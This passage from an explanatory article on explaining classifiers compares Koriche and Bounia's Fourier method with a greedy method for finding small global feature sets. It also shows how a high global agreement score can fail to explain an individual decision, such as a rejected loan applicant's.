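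The difference was much smaller on real data. Koriche and Bounia converted the features of nine public data sets to binary, trained small neural networks on them, and ran each method six times per data set for every k from 1 to 5. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy method in 211. The table gives scores and times for five of the data sets at k = 5.

| Data set | Features | Best set found: Fourier | Best set found: greedy | Fourier score | Greedy score | Fourier time (s) |
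|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 244 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 0.751 | 0.746 | 397 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 949 |
| Mushroom | 20 | 24 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 0.817 | 0.815 | 1,998 |
| Credit | 20 | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 0.783 | 0.779 | 2,464 |

The greedy method took a fraction of a second, and its score was never more than 0.018 below the best. The Fourier method's score was never more than 0.004 below the best. The Fourier method also returned the same set in all six runs for each of the 45 combinations of data set and size, while the greedy method did so for only 24.

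These results provide little evidence about the theoretical guarantee. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, and the global score of a two-class classifier is always at least 0.5. On the credit data, where the best score is 0.783, even the empty set would satisfy the guarantee. They also used one hundredth of the samples the theorem requires, so the good results show that the method works better than its analysis predicts.

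For data sets this small, simpler methods also need fewer queries. With 20 features and k = 5, the Fourier method queries the classifier about 35 billion times, although there are only about a million possible inputs. One could classify all of them and compute every score exactly. Alternatively, one could estimate the score of each of the 15,504 sets of five features from 207 random pairs, which would give the same guarantee as the Fourier method with about 6.4 million queries.

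The Fourier method should have an advantage when d is large, since the number of sets of five features grows roughly as d⁵. It found hidden parities of three features among 128 in under four minutes. But Koriche and Bounia report that on real data with about 60 features, a run takes several hours and no feature passes the second step, because the classifier's dependence is spread over too many features.

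Assuming that features are independent causes a different problem. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, the best set of three features has a score of 0.862. It tests whether a person is over 31, has more than two prior offences, and belongs to the age group under 25. Because the method draws the two age features independently, about half of the random people in the group under 25 are also over 31. The score therefore partly reflects how the network classifies people who cannot exist. Koriche and Bounia name dependent features as a limitation and suggest Bayesian networks as a possible extension.

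### When the average hides one person

A global explanation can have a high score and still explain an individual decision poorly. Suppose a bank rejects 1 per cent of applicants. The empty set then has a global score of 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98, so at δ = 0.95 the minimum explanation of the whole classifier is empty. But for a rejected applicant, the empty set's agreement probability is only 0.01.

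Choosing a non-empty set does not prevent this. The earlier four-feature tree outputs 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all on, or if feature 1 is off and feature 4 is on. Its only minimum global explanation at δ = 0.8 is {1, 4}.

| Inputs | Number | Agreement with features 1 and 4 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 off | 8 | 1 |
| Feature 1 on, class 0 | 6 | 3/4 |
| Feature 1 on, class 1 | 2 | 1/4 |

The average is 13/16. But for the instance with all four features on, three quarters of the inputs that share its values for features 1 and 4 get the other class. Features 1, 2 and 3 determine its class.

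The global score limits how many inputs can have low agreement. Because the score is the average agreement, a score of 0.98 means that at most 20 per cent of inputs can have agreement below 0.9. The guarantee of Blanc and colleagues also holds only for most random inputs, but their algorithm chooses a separate set of features for each input, while a global explanation uses the same features for every input.

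The rejected applicant can check whether a global explanation applies to her by sampling completions of her application. If too few of them receive the same decision she did, she needs an explanation of the decision in her case, and the hardness results for single decisions apply again.
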